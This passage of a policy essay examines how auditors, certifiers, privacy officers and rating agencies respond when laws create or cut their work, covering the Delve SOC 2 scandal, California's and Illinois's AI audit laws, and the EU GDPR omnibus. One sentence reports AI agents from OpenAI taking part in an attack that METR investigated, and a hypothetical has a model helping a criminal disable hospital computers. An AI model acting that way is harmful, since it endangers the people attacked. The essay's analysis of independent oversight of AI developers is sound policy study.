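Delve denied the allegations. It said that it did not issue reports, that independent auditors were responsible for the opinions, and that customers could choose their own auditor. It also said that what DeepDelver called pre-filled evidence was a set of standard templates. The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, reported that the founders called the posts "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor, not a whistleblower" in a video on 3 April. According to Observatorio Global UDLAP's summary of a TechCrunch article, Delve also removed substandard audit firms from its network and offered free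 re-audits, and its co-founder Karun Kaushik admitted that the company "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards. Delve and its backer, the start-up investor Y Combinator, parted ways.

Auditors' conclusions follow a standard form, so 259 of them should be very similar, which makes identical wording weaker evidence than it looks. The missing word is harder to explain because it suggests that nobody read the conclusion carefully before signing it, but careless copying doesn't prove that anyone invented evidence. The claim about early conclusions matters far more because, if it is true, the auditors certified events that had not happened yet.

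The AICPA, the accountants' professional body, says in a notice on its page *System and Organization Controls* that it is looking into anonymous allegations about a SOC compliance vendor. The notice doesn't name the vendor, though the description fits Delve. It reports no outcome, and the allegations remain unproven. The AICPA says it will take action against members who broke professional standards and can refer unlicensed firms to state regulators. It has much less power over a software company, so even if the inquiry confirms the allegations, only the accountants might be punished.

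The case also gives a little evidence about how hard it is to switch compliance vendors. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* names Wispr Flow and 11x among the clients that announced they were moving to rival platforms. They evidently thought leaving was manageable, at least once staying had become embarrassing. But if DeepDelver's account is right, these customers had few real records or routines to move. They were also replacing a vendor while keeping the same kind of report, which is much easier than adapting to a new rule.

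### How the accountants responded

The AICPA responded to the wider problem by tightening its checks on auditors. CPA firms already review each other's work, but a reviewer might look at only one SOC 2 file, and a copied report can look fine on its own. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes a May alert in which the AICPA told reviewers to look at how firms use outside platforms and whether their timetables are reasonable. Where the risk seems high, reviewers may compare about five engagements. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are all identical, the work does not meet professional standards.

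The accountants kept the SOC 2 report and added work for the people who check it. They also had a commercial reason to defend it, since Sean Linton, who chairs the AICPA's SOC 2 working group, expects software vendors to target financial audits next. But in this dispute the accountants wanted more demanding examinations while the vendors were selling speed, so the compliance trades do not all share the same interests.

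Customers may matter more than either of them. Jeff Brown, an IANS faculty member, said that hundreds of companies had apparently accepted pre-filled evidence without questioning it. Many companies buy a SOC 2 report because a contract requires one, and if software lets them get it with a few clicks, they have little reason to complain that their own customers learn almost nothing from it. The same could happen with AI rules. Businesses that spend months on a useless requirement are likely to lobby for its repeal. A vendor that cuts the work to an afternoon removes much of that pressure, and the requirement may survive because hardly anyone finds it worth opposing.

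## US laws that create a market for AI auditors

Certifiers and software vendors mostly sell to companies that don't have to buy. In 2026, American legislators began to create a more secure market for AI auditors. Illinois now requires developers of the most advanced models to undergo an outside audit every year, which brings auditors customers. From 2029, California will forbid anyone to sell certain AI audits without registering with the state, which can keep out competitors. An auditor with both advantages would lose a lot if legislators changed their minds.

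### What the enacted laws require

Illinois's SB 315 comes closest to creating a captive market for auditors. According to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, frontier developers must publish a safety framework, update it annually and have an independent third party audit them every year. The act also sets rules for accessing, retaining and publishing the audit results. Transparency Coalition campaigns for AI legislation and tried to influence this bill by commenting on its wording.

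California passed two laws that work together. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to write criteria for designating independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies with expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. AB 1405 sets up a public registry of AI auditors. Anthropic supported both. It explained in a letter, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), that auditors assess the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, while IVOs can assess the models themselves.

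Suppose a developer commits in its SB 53 framework to running a biological-weapons test before every release. An auditor would check that the developer ran the test and followed its own procedure for acting on the result. An IVO could judge whether the test can detect a dangerous model.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders check | Frontier developers | The risks of an AI system or model | Controls needed to comply with state law |
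| Who may do it | An independent third party | Firms, nonprofits and universities the state designates | Anyone on the state registry |
| Must a company hire one? | Yes, every year | No | No |
| Who pays | Presumably the developer | The assessed company may pay market rates | The audited company may pay a reasonable fee |
| Fixed in statute | The yearly audit and the framework | Basic tests of expertise and independence | Registration, independence rules, special terms for accountants |
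| Who can change it | The legislature; developers revise their own frameworks | The agency, for most criteria | The agency can add rules; the rest needs a new law |

Of these laws, only the one in Illinois guarantees auditors any work, and not much. If ten developers each paid a hypothetical $1 million a year, the whole market would be worth $10 million. California has so far decided who may audit but hasn't required anyone to be audited. Under SB 813, no developer has to engage an IVO, and the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney calls the framework voluntary in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

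Lawsuits could still create some demand for audits in California. Under SB 813, if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed one of the state's identified standards is relevant to the case but not conclusive. Suppose a model helps a criminal shut down a hospital's computers and the patients sue the developer. The developer could show the jury a favourable audit, or might have to explain why it didn't get one. The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade association for software companies, warned that this clause could make voluntary audits "a de facto expectation".

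Virginia's HB 797 goes less far. It requires a legislative commission to study the licensing of AI auditors and recommend a bill, which legislators could consider in early 2027. Licensing would probably be more exclusive than California's registry, since a licensing agency can reject applicants. Transparency Coalition already expects Virginia to be a good place for start-ups that want to become verifiers.

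### How California's bills became law

Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026, and they are chapters 179 and 178, respectively, of that year's statutes. Published accounts disagree about whether SB 813 passed, probably because the Senate's appropriations committee held SB 813 in May 2025 and AB 1405 that August, which stopped both for the year. Legislators revived the bills in 2026 and gave both final approval on 30 August. Some summaries are outdated. For example, GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) prints the signed text below a description of an earlier draft, which would have created a state AI commission.

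SB 813 has changed so much that old summaries of it are misleading. It began in February 2025 as a bill about how long occupational therapists keep their records. A month later, legislators turned it into a bill directing the state's attorney general to designate private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, its developer could use the certificate as a defence against liability, except in cases of intentional misconduct. Legislators soon weakened this defence to a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, then removed the presumption in January 2026.

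The liability shield would have been very valuable to certifiers. Suppose a developer faces a 1 percent chance each year of losing a $500 million lawsuit, which is an expected loss of $5 million a year. If a certificate halved that chance, it would save the developer an average of $2.5 million a year, and the developer could sensibly pay almost that much for it. Certifiers would have had eager customers without any mandate, and a strong reason to defend the shield against later legislatures.

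It is not clear who defeated the shield. CalMatters lists the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Children's Advocacy Institute and Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members sue companies, among the groups that opposed SB 813 at some point. By the final vote, the official analysis listed only BSA as an opponent, so removing the shield may have satisfied the others. The shield was the most valuable benefit any draft offered verifiers, but its removal is weak evidence of how effectively established verifiers would defend such a privilege, because no verifier had one yet.

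### What the registry does for accountants

Getting onto California's registry should be fairly easy. According to the text of the law in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor gives the agency its contact details, its certifications, a description of its services and its standard procedures, and does not have to take an exam. Auditors may not check systems they helped to design, and the people assigned to an audit must together have the necessary skills.

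The fee could be a bigger obstacle. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports that the agency expected an earlier version of the registry to cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The law lets the agency recover its reasonable costs through fees. If 100 auditors split $5 million equally, each would pay $50,000 a year. KPMG could easily afford that, but a four-person firm might not be able to. However, the state might pay part of the cost from general taxation.

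The rule is also broad. A 2025 version applied only to audits that a state law required, but the final version applies to any audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. That seems to include checking whether a developer follows its SB 53 framework, as well as checking a bank's credit-scoring software. It probably doesn't include testing what a model can do, so METR could continue its usual testing without registering but might have to register before auditing a developer's compliance.

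The law has special rules for accountants. Amendments made on 25 August 2026, five days before the final vote, let licensed accountants satisfy its independence rules by following their profession's own standards, including the AICPA's code of conduct. The California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints about accountants, while the Government Operations Agency oversees other auditors and can remove them from the registry.

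This matters most if the rules change. The agency may add professional standards for registered auditors, but the law treats accountants as already meeting them. If the agency decided in 2031 that no auditor may take more than a tenth of its income from one client, a small evaluator that relied on one client would have to find others or stop auditing. An accountancy firm could carry on as long as its own profession's rules allowed it. To bind accountants to the new limit, the state would have to amend the law, and accountants would have a reason to object.

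A reasonable argument for the exemption is that accountants already need a licence and can lose it for misconduct, so a second set of rules might add cost without improving their audits. But the exemption is also very close to what the profession had asked for.

*California Counts on California CPAs* (2026), a set of briefing papers from CalCPA, the state's accountancy association, asks legislators to build AI assurance on the profession's existing framework and not to rely on providers without comparable independence, standards and oversight. One paper says of a new trust model, "we already have one". The Board of Accountancy, a state regulator, had objected in 2025 that AB 1405 would create inconsistencies in who could perform audits and might lead to overlapping oversight. The official analysis that followed the August amendments does not list the board among the opponents.

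This evidence is circumstantial. CalCPA's papers do not mention AB 1405, and the association took no recorded position on it, though it could have asked for the amendment in private. SB 813 also has terms that favor accountants. It directs the agency to align its criteria with existing professional audit standards where practicable, and to accept reports that accountants or others have already prepared for similar requirements.

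Accountants will be well organised if they ever have to defend these terms. CalCPA has nearly 40,000 members, out of more than 115,000 licensed accountants in California, and holds an annual event where members meet legislators. People join for training, contacts and professional standing, which fits Mancur Olson's by-product theory of lobbying. Evaluators of frontier models have no such association.

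### Who wanted the laws

Few of the firms that would do the audits took a public position. A-LIGN, which sells security and compliance audits, supported AB 1405, and Eticas, which audits algorithms, supported SB 813. OpenAI, METR and Schellman appear on neither of CalMatters' lists. The lists leave out private conversations with legislators, but they suggest that auditors were not the main force behind either bill.

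Fathom, a nonprofit that developed the idea of independent verification organisations and promotes it to legislators around the country, was more important. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom as the source of the January version, which in California usually means that the organisation proposed the bill to its author. The August analysis credits only the author. Fathom takes money from philanthropists and refuses corporate donations, so it won't earn audit fees if the model spreads. But its reputation depends on the model, which is enough to make it part of a constituency as defined here.

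Another nonprofit, TechEquity Action, told legislators that AB 1405 would create a "professional sector of AI auditors" and high-quality jobs, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). It wanted auditors to hold companies to account, and apparently also saw an auditing industry with its own income as a benefit. But TechEquity is also listed as an opponent of SB 813, so it did not support every proposal that would give auditors work.

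Anthropic's support is more surprising, because it would be one of the companies under examination. It argued that outsiders need to "check the homework" of AI developers and that developers should eventually have to accept such checks. Anthropic may believe this, but it also already works with several outside evaluators, so a mandate would require less change from it than from a rival that has none.

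The companies that opposed the bills made an argument much like the case for entrenchment. BSA wrote that a general framework for auditors "risks predetermining the regulator solution" before legislators had identified the problem. It preferred impact assessments, which companies can do themselves. Its members have an obvious interest in avoiding outside audits, but the worry about timing is reasonable. By 2029, California will have a register of people who sell AI audits, whether or not it has decided that audits are the right tool, and those people will probably argue for audits.

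In 2021 New York City passed a law requiring bias audits of software used in hiring. When California's Assembly staff examined AB 1405 in 2025, they found many AI auditing firms and attributed this largely to the New York law. This supports the first step of the entrenchment argument, that a rule requiring audits creates firms to supply them, but it doesn't show whether those firms would fight a redesign of the hiring law.

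The legislature sided with Anthropic and the nonprofits against most of organised business, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology trade group. But the businesses lost little, because AB 1405 now applies from 2029 instead of 2027, and neither law makes a private company buy anything.

### Who can qualify as a verifier

SB 813 leaves the Government Operations Agency to decide what makes a good verifier and gives it until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria. The agency should consult auditors and IVOs where appropriate, and it must set up working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Once the first IVOs are in place, they can advise on the rules for admitting later ones. If they recommend high standards, the agency would struggle to tell whether they did so because good verification is difficult or because they wanted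 to keep the group small.

It would struggle partly because nobody knows how to do this work reliably. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), an overview by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), calls it notoriously difficult to build evaluations that measure what assessors want to measure. If the agency can't easily check a verifier's results, it may judge verifiers by their credentials instead, which would favor firms that already have many.

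An IVO may take payment from the company it assesses, as long as the amount does not depend on the findings. But the agency must consider whether the IVO has any "operational or management dependence" on that company. METR accepts free model usage but no payment. As Stan pointed out, it ran its inquiry into OpenAI's agents with a model from the same family as the ones that took part in the attack. A strict official could decide that METR depends on OpenAI in its operations, yet approve a commercial firm that OpenAI pays.

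The agency can correct mistakes like this fairly easily, since SB 813 requires it to review its criteria regularly and revise them as technology and practice change. That makes the law much less rigid than one that lists approved tests. But the final law lacks a safeguard that was in the 2025 version, under which a designation would have expired after three years and the attorney general could have revoked it if new technology had made the verifier's methods obsolete. The final law sets no expiry date, and its grounds for suspension mostly concern misconduct, conflicts of interest and poor security.

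### Schellman's call for qualifications

Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, released on 29 September 2026, agreed to monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in outside auditors or evaluators to assess whether the controls work. An independent committee of each company's board is supposed to oversee the findings and the company's response. In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion piece for Fortune, Desai (2026) objected that the accord does not specify who is qualified to do these assessments, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest.

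Avani Desai runs the certifier Schellman, which sells the kind of accredited assurance she discusses, as the article discloses. She wants minimum qualifications for assessors, published methods, disclosure of conflicts of interest, independent quality reviews and, "where appropriate", accreditation. Schellman would meet most of these requirements easily, but a new nonprofit staffed by machine-learning researchers might struggle to.

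Her argument is still a good one. Under the accord as she describes it, a developer that hired a friendly firm, agreed on narrow questions and published a favourable report would have kept the same promise as one that paid for a thorough examination. Desai also concedes that assurance professionals are not automatically qualified. They know how to examine governance and evidence, she writes, while technical evaluators understand how models behave. If the rules required both kinds of expertise, Schellman might have to hire more people like METR's.

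A firm can gain as much from fewer competitors as from more customers. Suppose ten firms equally share a market worth $20 million a year, so each earns $2 million. If a new mandate doubled the market, each would earn $4 million. Five of the firms would earn the same amount each if a new qualification instead excluded the other five and the market stayed the same size. Developers would then have half as many assessors to choose from, and the remaining firms could probably charge more.

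Desai's article is mostly about who is qualified to do the work, since the accord had already promised the work itself. California's accountants also focused on who should do it. CalCPA advised legislators not to move too quickly because the standards for AI assurance were still developing. A trade that only wanted more customers would be unlikely to recommend delay. Accountants may have been willing to wait for a market in which they would have an advantage.

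### Whether anyone defended the template

Assurance firms and their allies appear to have lobbied for more auditing and for control over who may audit, but not for keeping capability thresholds or company-written safety frameworks. Desai and CalCPA did not ask anyone to keep either, and neither did Anthropic or BSA in the arguments quoted in California's bill analyses.

The state bills were a weak test of whether firms would defend company-written safety frameworks. None of the bills proposed to replace these frameworks, so a firm that liked them had no reason to defend them in the California legislature. AB 1405 even reinforces them slightly, since every report by a registered auditor has to describe whether the company followed its own internal safety standards, where these are within the audit's scope.

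The federal FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is a somewhat better test. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. They introduced the bill in July 2026, and it was still in committee in early September. A June discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), had already included independent verification.

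Fathom's announcement describes a design in which the government would license competing verifiers and hold verifiers and developers to one public standard, adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk. The law would not prescribe a testing method. The government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work proved inadequate in practice.

If that description is right, the bill could be a partial redesign. A developer that followed its own framework perfectly could still fail, because the verifier would judge whether the framework was good enough. Fathom welcomed the bill but wanted it to give the government more tools to make companies fix problems early. Fathom's standing depends on verification, and it presumably supported this change to the template because it would give verifiers a bigger role. That fits the view that compliance businesses profit from change, although Fathom sells nothing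 and the bill may never pass.

Commercial auditors could react differently once they earn income from required audits. This is most likely in Illinois, because SB 315 puts the annual audit and the company-written framework in the same act. A legislator who wanted to replace the framework with a state licence would have to reopen the section that gives auditors their income. The auditors might then defend the whole act, including parts they don't care about, unless the new bill gave them as much work.

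## What the privacy profession did when the EU reopened the GDPR

The auditors that developers will hire under Illinois's law have earned almost nothing from it so far, so nobody can observe how they would defend that income. Europe's data protection officers have had years to get used to their income, and many of their jobs exist because of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which has applied since May 2018. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to revise it.

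### A job that the law created

The GDPR requires some organisations to appoint a data protection officer. These include public authorities and any organisation whose main business involves large-scale monitoring of people or large-scale use of sensitive data, such as health records. The officer, who can be an employee or an outside contractor, advises the organisation on the law, checks whether it complies, and acts as the contact for the regulator. The organisation may not tell the officer how to do this work or dismiss the officer for doing it.

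These jobs last because a hospital must have a data protection officer for as long as it treats patients, whereas a company can let an ISO certificate lapse if customers stop asking for it. Each new piece of software may also need a risk assessment, a contract with the supplier and an entry in the hospital's records.

Germany created more of these jobs than the GDPR did. Its national law also requires a data protection officer at any company where at least 20 people regularly process personal data by computer. A furniture maker with 25 office workers therefore needs one, though the GDPR alone probably wouldn't require it.

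In 2016 the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), which sells training and certificates, forecast that Europe would need at least 28,000 data protection officers. In 2019 it estimated from national registers that about 500,000 European organisations had appointed one. The number of officers is smaller than that because an outside officer can serve dozens of organisations. If each officer served three on average, there would be roughly 170,000 officers.

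The IAPP's membership rose from about 10,000 in 2012 to more than 50,000 in 2019, but its members live all over the world, and some joined because of American privacy laws. The number of certificates is no better a measure, because one person can hold several and someone who passes an exam may never work as a data protection officer.

### What the Commission proposed

The Digital Omnibus consists of two bills. One, already law, postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties. The other covers the GDPR, cookies, data sharing and the reporting of security incidents. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, the Commission argues that the changes in this second bill are technical and preserve the standard of protection.

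The proposal's most disputed change was to the definition of personal data. Suppose a hospital replaces patients' names with codes, keeps the key, and sends the records to a laboratory with no realistic way to get it. The records would be personal data for the hospital but not for the laboratory, so the GDPR would not apply to what the laboratory did with them. The Commission presented this as codifying a recent court ruling. It also wanted the power to set criteria for when such coded, or pseudonymised, data stops being personal for a given organisation.

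The bill would also make it easier to train AI models on personal data, and let organisations refuse or charge for requests they consider abusive. They would have to report only data breaches likely to cause a high risk to people, and would have 96 hours to do so instead of 72. Browsers would automatically send websites a user's cookie choices, which would remove many cookie banners. A separate omnibus bill would exempt most organisations with fewer than 750 employees from keeping a record of processing activities, a list of what personal data they use and why. The current limit is 250.

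These proposals would have changed how much work data protection officers had and how much their advice mattered, but none would have abolished the role.

The GDPR had not changed by December 2026. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The Parliament should settle its own in February 2027 (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026), and the two will then negotiate. The proposal could still change a good deal, since members of the Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, by the count in GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*.

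### What each group asked for

CEDPO, a confederation of national associations of data protection officers, surveyed practitioners on each proposal. Its *Omnibus Survey Report* (2026) covers 672 responses, mostly from officers, compliance staff and lawyers. About 28 percent agreed with the new definition of personal data, and a majority disagreed. Practical measures such as a common template for reporting incidents were much more popular.

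BvD, the German association of data protection officers that founded the European federation EFDPO, responded similarly. Its position on the package supported merged reporting duties and standard contract clauses but opposed any reduction in protection (BvD, 2025).

Regulators took a similar line. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, issued a joint opinion with the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions. Their opinion, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), supports simplification, including a higher threshold for reporting breaches, but raises key concerns. According to the law firm Clifford Chance (2026), which set out the opinion alongside the proposals, the regulators opposed the new definition and the Commission's proposed power over pseudonymised data, among other points.

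Campaigners were more hostile. The consumer federation BEUC argued in *Protecting EU data and privacy rights in the Digital Omnibus* (2026) that the bill went far beyond targeted changes. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) said it would not accept the new definition under any circumstances, though it could accept a few other amendments if legislators tightened them.

The table sorts the demands by what they would preserve or change. It includes the campaign group noyb's survey of privacy professionals, as reported by PPC Land.

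| Who asked | Keep professional roles | Keep or strengthen protections | Simplify |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEDPO's respondents | Some wanted more organisations to need an officer, and compulsory certificates for advisers | Keep the definition of personal data | One entry point and common templates for incident reports |
| BvD | Keep Germany's wider duty to appoint officers | No lower level of protection | Merge reporting duties, cut duplicate records |
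| Professionals in noyb's survey | – | Stricter rules for large companies | Approved templates, clear lists of allowed and banned uses |
| EDPB and EDPS | – | Keep the definition | Report fewer breaches |
| EDRi | – | Keep the definition | A few narrow amendments |

Only the officers asked for anything in the first column. Many others also asked for what is in the second, so it is hard to tell whether the officers were protecting the public or their jobs.

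The businesses that sell services around the GDPR had narrower interests. The consent-software company iubenda, whose customers need cookie banners, wrote in *Parliament adopts the AI Omnibus* that deleting the proposed cookie provisions would significantly reduce the risk to its industry. The entrenchment argument would predict this position from a company whose product is tied closely to the existing rule. Lawyers can sell advice on either version of the rules, but one of them, Lokke Moerel of Morrison Foerster, still wrote for the IAPP that the proposals on AI training "miss the mark and create more issues than they simplify", as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

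The IAPP describes itself as policy neutral and does not lobby for either side. This fits poorly with Mancur Olson's by-product theory, since the association already has exam fees and dues that could pay for lobbying. It can instead profit from the reform through continuing education. White's article counts towards the continuing education that members need to keep their certificates, and slides from a session called *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus* cover the GDPR and AI Act changes together.

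### Whether officers defended their own paperwork

Officers who wanted to protect their workload would probably have resisted cuts to the tasks that took the most time. In noyb's survey, those were the record of processing activities, followed by formal risk assessments. People's requests to see their own data, which the Commission wanted to limit, were a small burden, with more than 70 percent of respondents saying they caused some, little or no work.

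The respondents were willing to give up a lot of paperwork. About 80 percent said the contracts that organisations must sign with their data suppliers were hardly enforceable, and noyb proposed replacing them with direct legal duties for suppliers. With roughly 30 million businesses, the EU probably has more than 100 million of these contracts, so officers who review them would lose a lot of routine work if they were replaced. Some 83 percent also wanted an official list of permitted uses of data, and 91 percent wanted a list of banned ones, although clear lists would make expert interpretation less valuable.

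However, noyb, which campaigns for strong privacy rights, recruited the respondents through its social media accounts and a newsletter. The 510 valid responses came disproportionately from large organisations and from Ireland, Denmark and Germany. noyb collected them in July 2025, four months before the Commission published the bill, so respondents were describing their work rather than reacting to a particular cut.

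CEDPO's respondents were less favourable when they faced a specific cut. The report's section on exempting organisations with fewer than 750 employees from keeping records contains only negative comments. Some respondents argued that an organisation can't know whether its use of data is risky until it has listed what it uses. Others complained that data protection officers would lose resources. The first argument is a good one, and respondents suggested a simplified record for small organisations as an alternative. But these professionals complain about paperwork in general, and they still wanted to keep the largest piece of it.

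Their opposition to the new definition is harder to explain by self-interest. Some expected the definition to shrink the range of data that officers supervise. Others predicted more work, because somebody would have to judge case by case who could identify a person, and a profession that only wanted more billable hours might have welcomed the extra work.

They seem to have worried about status at least as much as workload. Among those who expected the reform to reduce their influence, the most common complaint was that other managers would gain authority over data protection. Some also pointed out that with fewer breaches to report, officers would sit on fewer crisis committees. People can resist a reform for reasons like these even if it doesn't affect their salaries.

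### How far the profession changed the text

The Council's October position keeps the existing definition of personal data. Officers, regulators and campaigners all wanted this, but the timing suggests that officers made little difference. White traces the member states' opposition back to February 2026, the same month the regulators published their opinion. CEDPO did not publish its survey until March. BvD had criticised the package in December 2025, but only in general terms.

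Agence Europe's *EU Council effectively kills proposed revision of GDPR* reports that the member states deleted the new definition in their first compromise and strengthened the EDPB's tasks. In *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), EDRi credited regulators, academics, civil society and other experts with the deletions. The regulators had formal standing that the officers lacked, and White describes the regulators' opinion as support for the member states' thinking. The member states may have reached the same conclusion independently.

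Points on which officers and regulators disagreed are better evidence. Officers were fairly open to the Commission's proposed power to decide when pseudonymised data stops being personal. In CEDPO's survey, about 47 percent agreed with it and 28 percent disagreed, though most of the written comments raised concerns. The regulators objected, and the member states dropped the power. According to a Council of the EU paper, a new article would instead give the regulators, through the EDPB, the role of issuing an opinion on the question.

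Officers also did not get what they wanted where governments had their own preferences. CEDPO's respondents welcomed a single entry point for incident reports, but the Council chose separate national ones. Many of their comments also supported the automatic cookie signal, which the Council rejected. According to Rudl, Germany and France had warned that the signal could hurt the European economy. The rejection suited consent-software companies, but opposition from two large governments is a more likely cause than the companies' lobbying.

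One small amendment, to Article 37, directly concerned data protection officers. It would have altered the duty to give the regulator an officer's contact details. The Council of the EU's June note, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), says the presidency removed the amendment after considering governments' positions. The existing duty benefits officers by making them visible to the regulator, but it also helps regulators, who need to know whom to call. Neither White's nor Rudl's account of the October position includes wider compulsory appointment or certified advisers, the ideas that would have helped the profession most.

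The regulators had questioned the need for a legal basis for AI training, according to noyb's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), but the Council's text still makes such training easier. Even so, critics of the GDPR see the regulators as the main winners. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (Truth on the Market, 2026) complained that the Council was giving more interpretive power to the same regulators whose strict readings had made reform necessary. If the critics are right, public authorities did more than any other group to protect the GDPR.

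Officers probably have more influence over details. In the summer of 2026 the EDPB consulted the public on a common template for reporting data breaches, and CEDPO welcomed the initiative and sent comments. A template can determine what thousands of people do after a breach. The officers who have to fill it in will read the drafts, but few legislators or campaigners will.

### Germany's plan to end its wider duty

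Germany has tested the profession's power more directly. On 4 December 2025, the chancellor and the heads of the state governments decided to abolish Germany's own requirement that companies appoint data protection officers and rely on the GDPR's narrower one. Germany can do this alone because the GDPR lets each country decide whether to require officers in more cases.

Five days later, BvD published its reply, *Die Rolle der Datenschutzbeauftragten (DSB) stärken* (2025). It argued that companies would keep all their other duties but lose the person who helped them comply, and that managers would then have to buy legal advice, which could cost more. BvD proposed cutting duplicate documentation and reporting instead. It was willing to give up some of its members' work to keep their position. This fits the entrenchment argument much better than anything the officers did in Brussels.

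BvD also predicted that many small and medium-sized companies would stop appointing officers because of the cost. BvD was probably right to worry. Suppose an outside officer has 40 small clients that each pay €3,000 a year. If half of them leave once the duty ends, the officer loses €60,000 a year. A lawyer who advises some of the same companies when they get into trouble might gain. Two groups that earn money from the GDPR would then have opposite interests in this reform.

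A year of opposition from the profession has not stopped it so far. In July 2026 the governing parties went further and planned blanket exemptions for small and medium-sized companies (Dachwitz 2026, *Schwarz-Rot will 99 Prozent der deutschen Unternehmen vom Datenschutz ausnehmen*). Officials and campaigners criticised that plan as well. In December, de lege data's *Bürokratieabbau per Hintertür* (2026) reported that the interior ministry was deleting the duty to appoint officers.

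This case comes close to meeting the outcome test. Germany's officers are numerous, and BvD, which has represented them for over 30 years, knew exactly what it stood to lose. The government still put reducing companies' costs ahead of the officers' objections. The officers had less help from regulators and rights groups than in Brussels. The GDPR's protections would formally stay the same, so those groups had less reason to treat the change as an attack on privacy itself.

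### The move into AI governance

Many privacy professionals already work on rules other than the GDPR. In 2024 the IAPP introduced a certificate in AI governance, and 69 percent of chief privacy officers in one of its surveys that year said they had taken on responsibility for AI. CEDPO's October 2026 conference still had data protection officers in its title, but the programme also covered digital governance and other European digital laws.

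The same thing happened with cybersecurity and finance. PwC Luxembourg's *Out of the shadows* (2026) found that 44 percent of the data protection officers it surveyed were subject to DORA, an EU law on the resilience of financial firms' computer systems. Another 11 percent took it into account because their clients had to comply. Luxembourg has an unusually large financial industry, so these percentages would probably be lower elsewhere.

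The skills overlap because the two jobs involve similar tasks. A privacy officer who assesses a hiring tool finds out what data it uses, asks how it could harm applicants, records the risks and recommends safeguards. An AI governance manager does much the same, but also asks about the model's accuracy and human oversight. Some of CEDPO's respondents wanted to formalize the overlap with combined impact assessments for the GDPR and the AI Act, and a map showing where meeting a requirement of one law also satisfies the other. These changes would make their knowledge even easier to reuse.

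In Oliver Williamson's terms, these people's assets are less specific than the entrenchment argument assumes. A privacy manager at a bank who could move to AI work within a few months would lose little if the GDPR were cut back. The outside officer with 40 small German clients would lose more, because a furniture maker that no longer has to buy privacy advice is unlikely to buy AI governance advice instead. The people who can move most easily may also have the most influence, because large companies employ them.

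So far, though, most of these professionals have added AI to their privacy work without having to give that work up. This shows that their skills are useful for a second rule while the first still exists. It is weaker evidence of what they would earn if the GDPR disappeared and thousands of them applied for the same AI jobs. They have also moved into enterprise AI management, not into testing frontier models.

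### How frontier AI differs

The GDPR covers millions of organisations, while frontier safety laws cover perhaps fifteen developers. If there are about 170,000 data protection officers, there are more than 200 of them for every outsider working full-time on frontier developers, even using the earlier high guess for the number of outsiders. A profession of that size can fill conferences, maintain associations in many countries and explain its views to local politicians, which frontier evaluators are too few to do.

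Evaluators may be no weaker than data protection officers. Olson argued that small groups organise more easily. Fifteen developers also depend on a few scarce experts, whereas a small German company can replace its data protection officer and will soon be able to go without one. A government that wanted to test models for dangerous capabilities would need to hire or consult the evaluators, but the German government can abolish data protection officers' positions without their help.

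The GDPR also had defenders that frontier frameworks mostly lack. Each EU country has an independent data protection authority, and people can use the law themselves to ask a company for their data or complain to a regulator. These rights give campaigners something concrete to defend and the public a reason to listen. SB 53 gives people no similar right to see how a developer set its thresholds for their own case. If a legislature proposed to replace those thresholds, evaluators might have to defend them without the regulators and campaigners who did most of the visible work of defending the GDPR.

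## What happened when older compliance trades faced reform

Germany's data protection officers do not yet know whether they will lose their legal position. Some older trades have already been reformed, so it is possible to see who asked for what and who got it. The US Congress ordered regulators to stop relying on credit rating agencies, and it exempted thousands of companies from a check by their auditors. The EU cut back sustainability reporting after audit firms had prepared to check the reports.

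### Credit ratings

A credit rating is an opinion, usually a grade such as AAA or BB, on how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. John Moody published his first grades for railroad bonds in 1909. By the end of the 1920s, agencies rated nearly every American bond issue, according to a letter from Moody's Investors Service (2008). Regulators later began to use the grades. Carrier Management (2013) reports that in 1936 the federal bank regulator banned banks from holding bonds below investment grade.

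The reliance on approved agencies began in 1975 with a rule from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. The SEC wanted any broker that failed to have enough liquid assets to pay its customers. When a broker added up its assets, it had to deduct a percentage of each investment's market value, called a haircut, to allow for a fall in price. The haircut on an ordinary bond was 2 to 9 percent if at least two approved agencies put the bond in one of their top four categories, and normally 15 percent otherwise (SEC, 2014).

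SEC staff decided that S&P, Moody's and Fitch qualified. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), the SEC never defined the approved status or specified how another agency might get it, and added only four more agencies by 2000. George Stigler's theory predicts that the agencies had asked for this barrier to entry and would fight to keep it.

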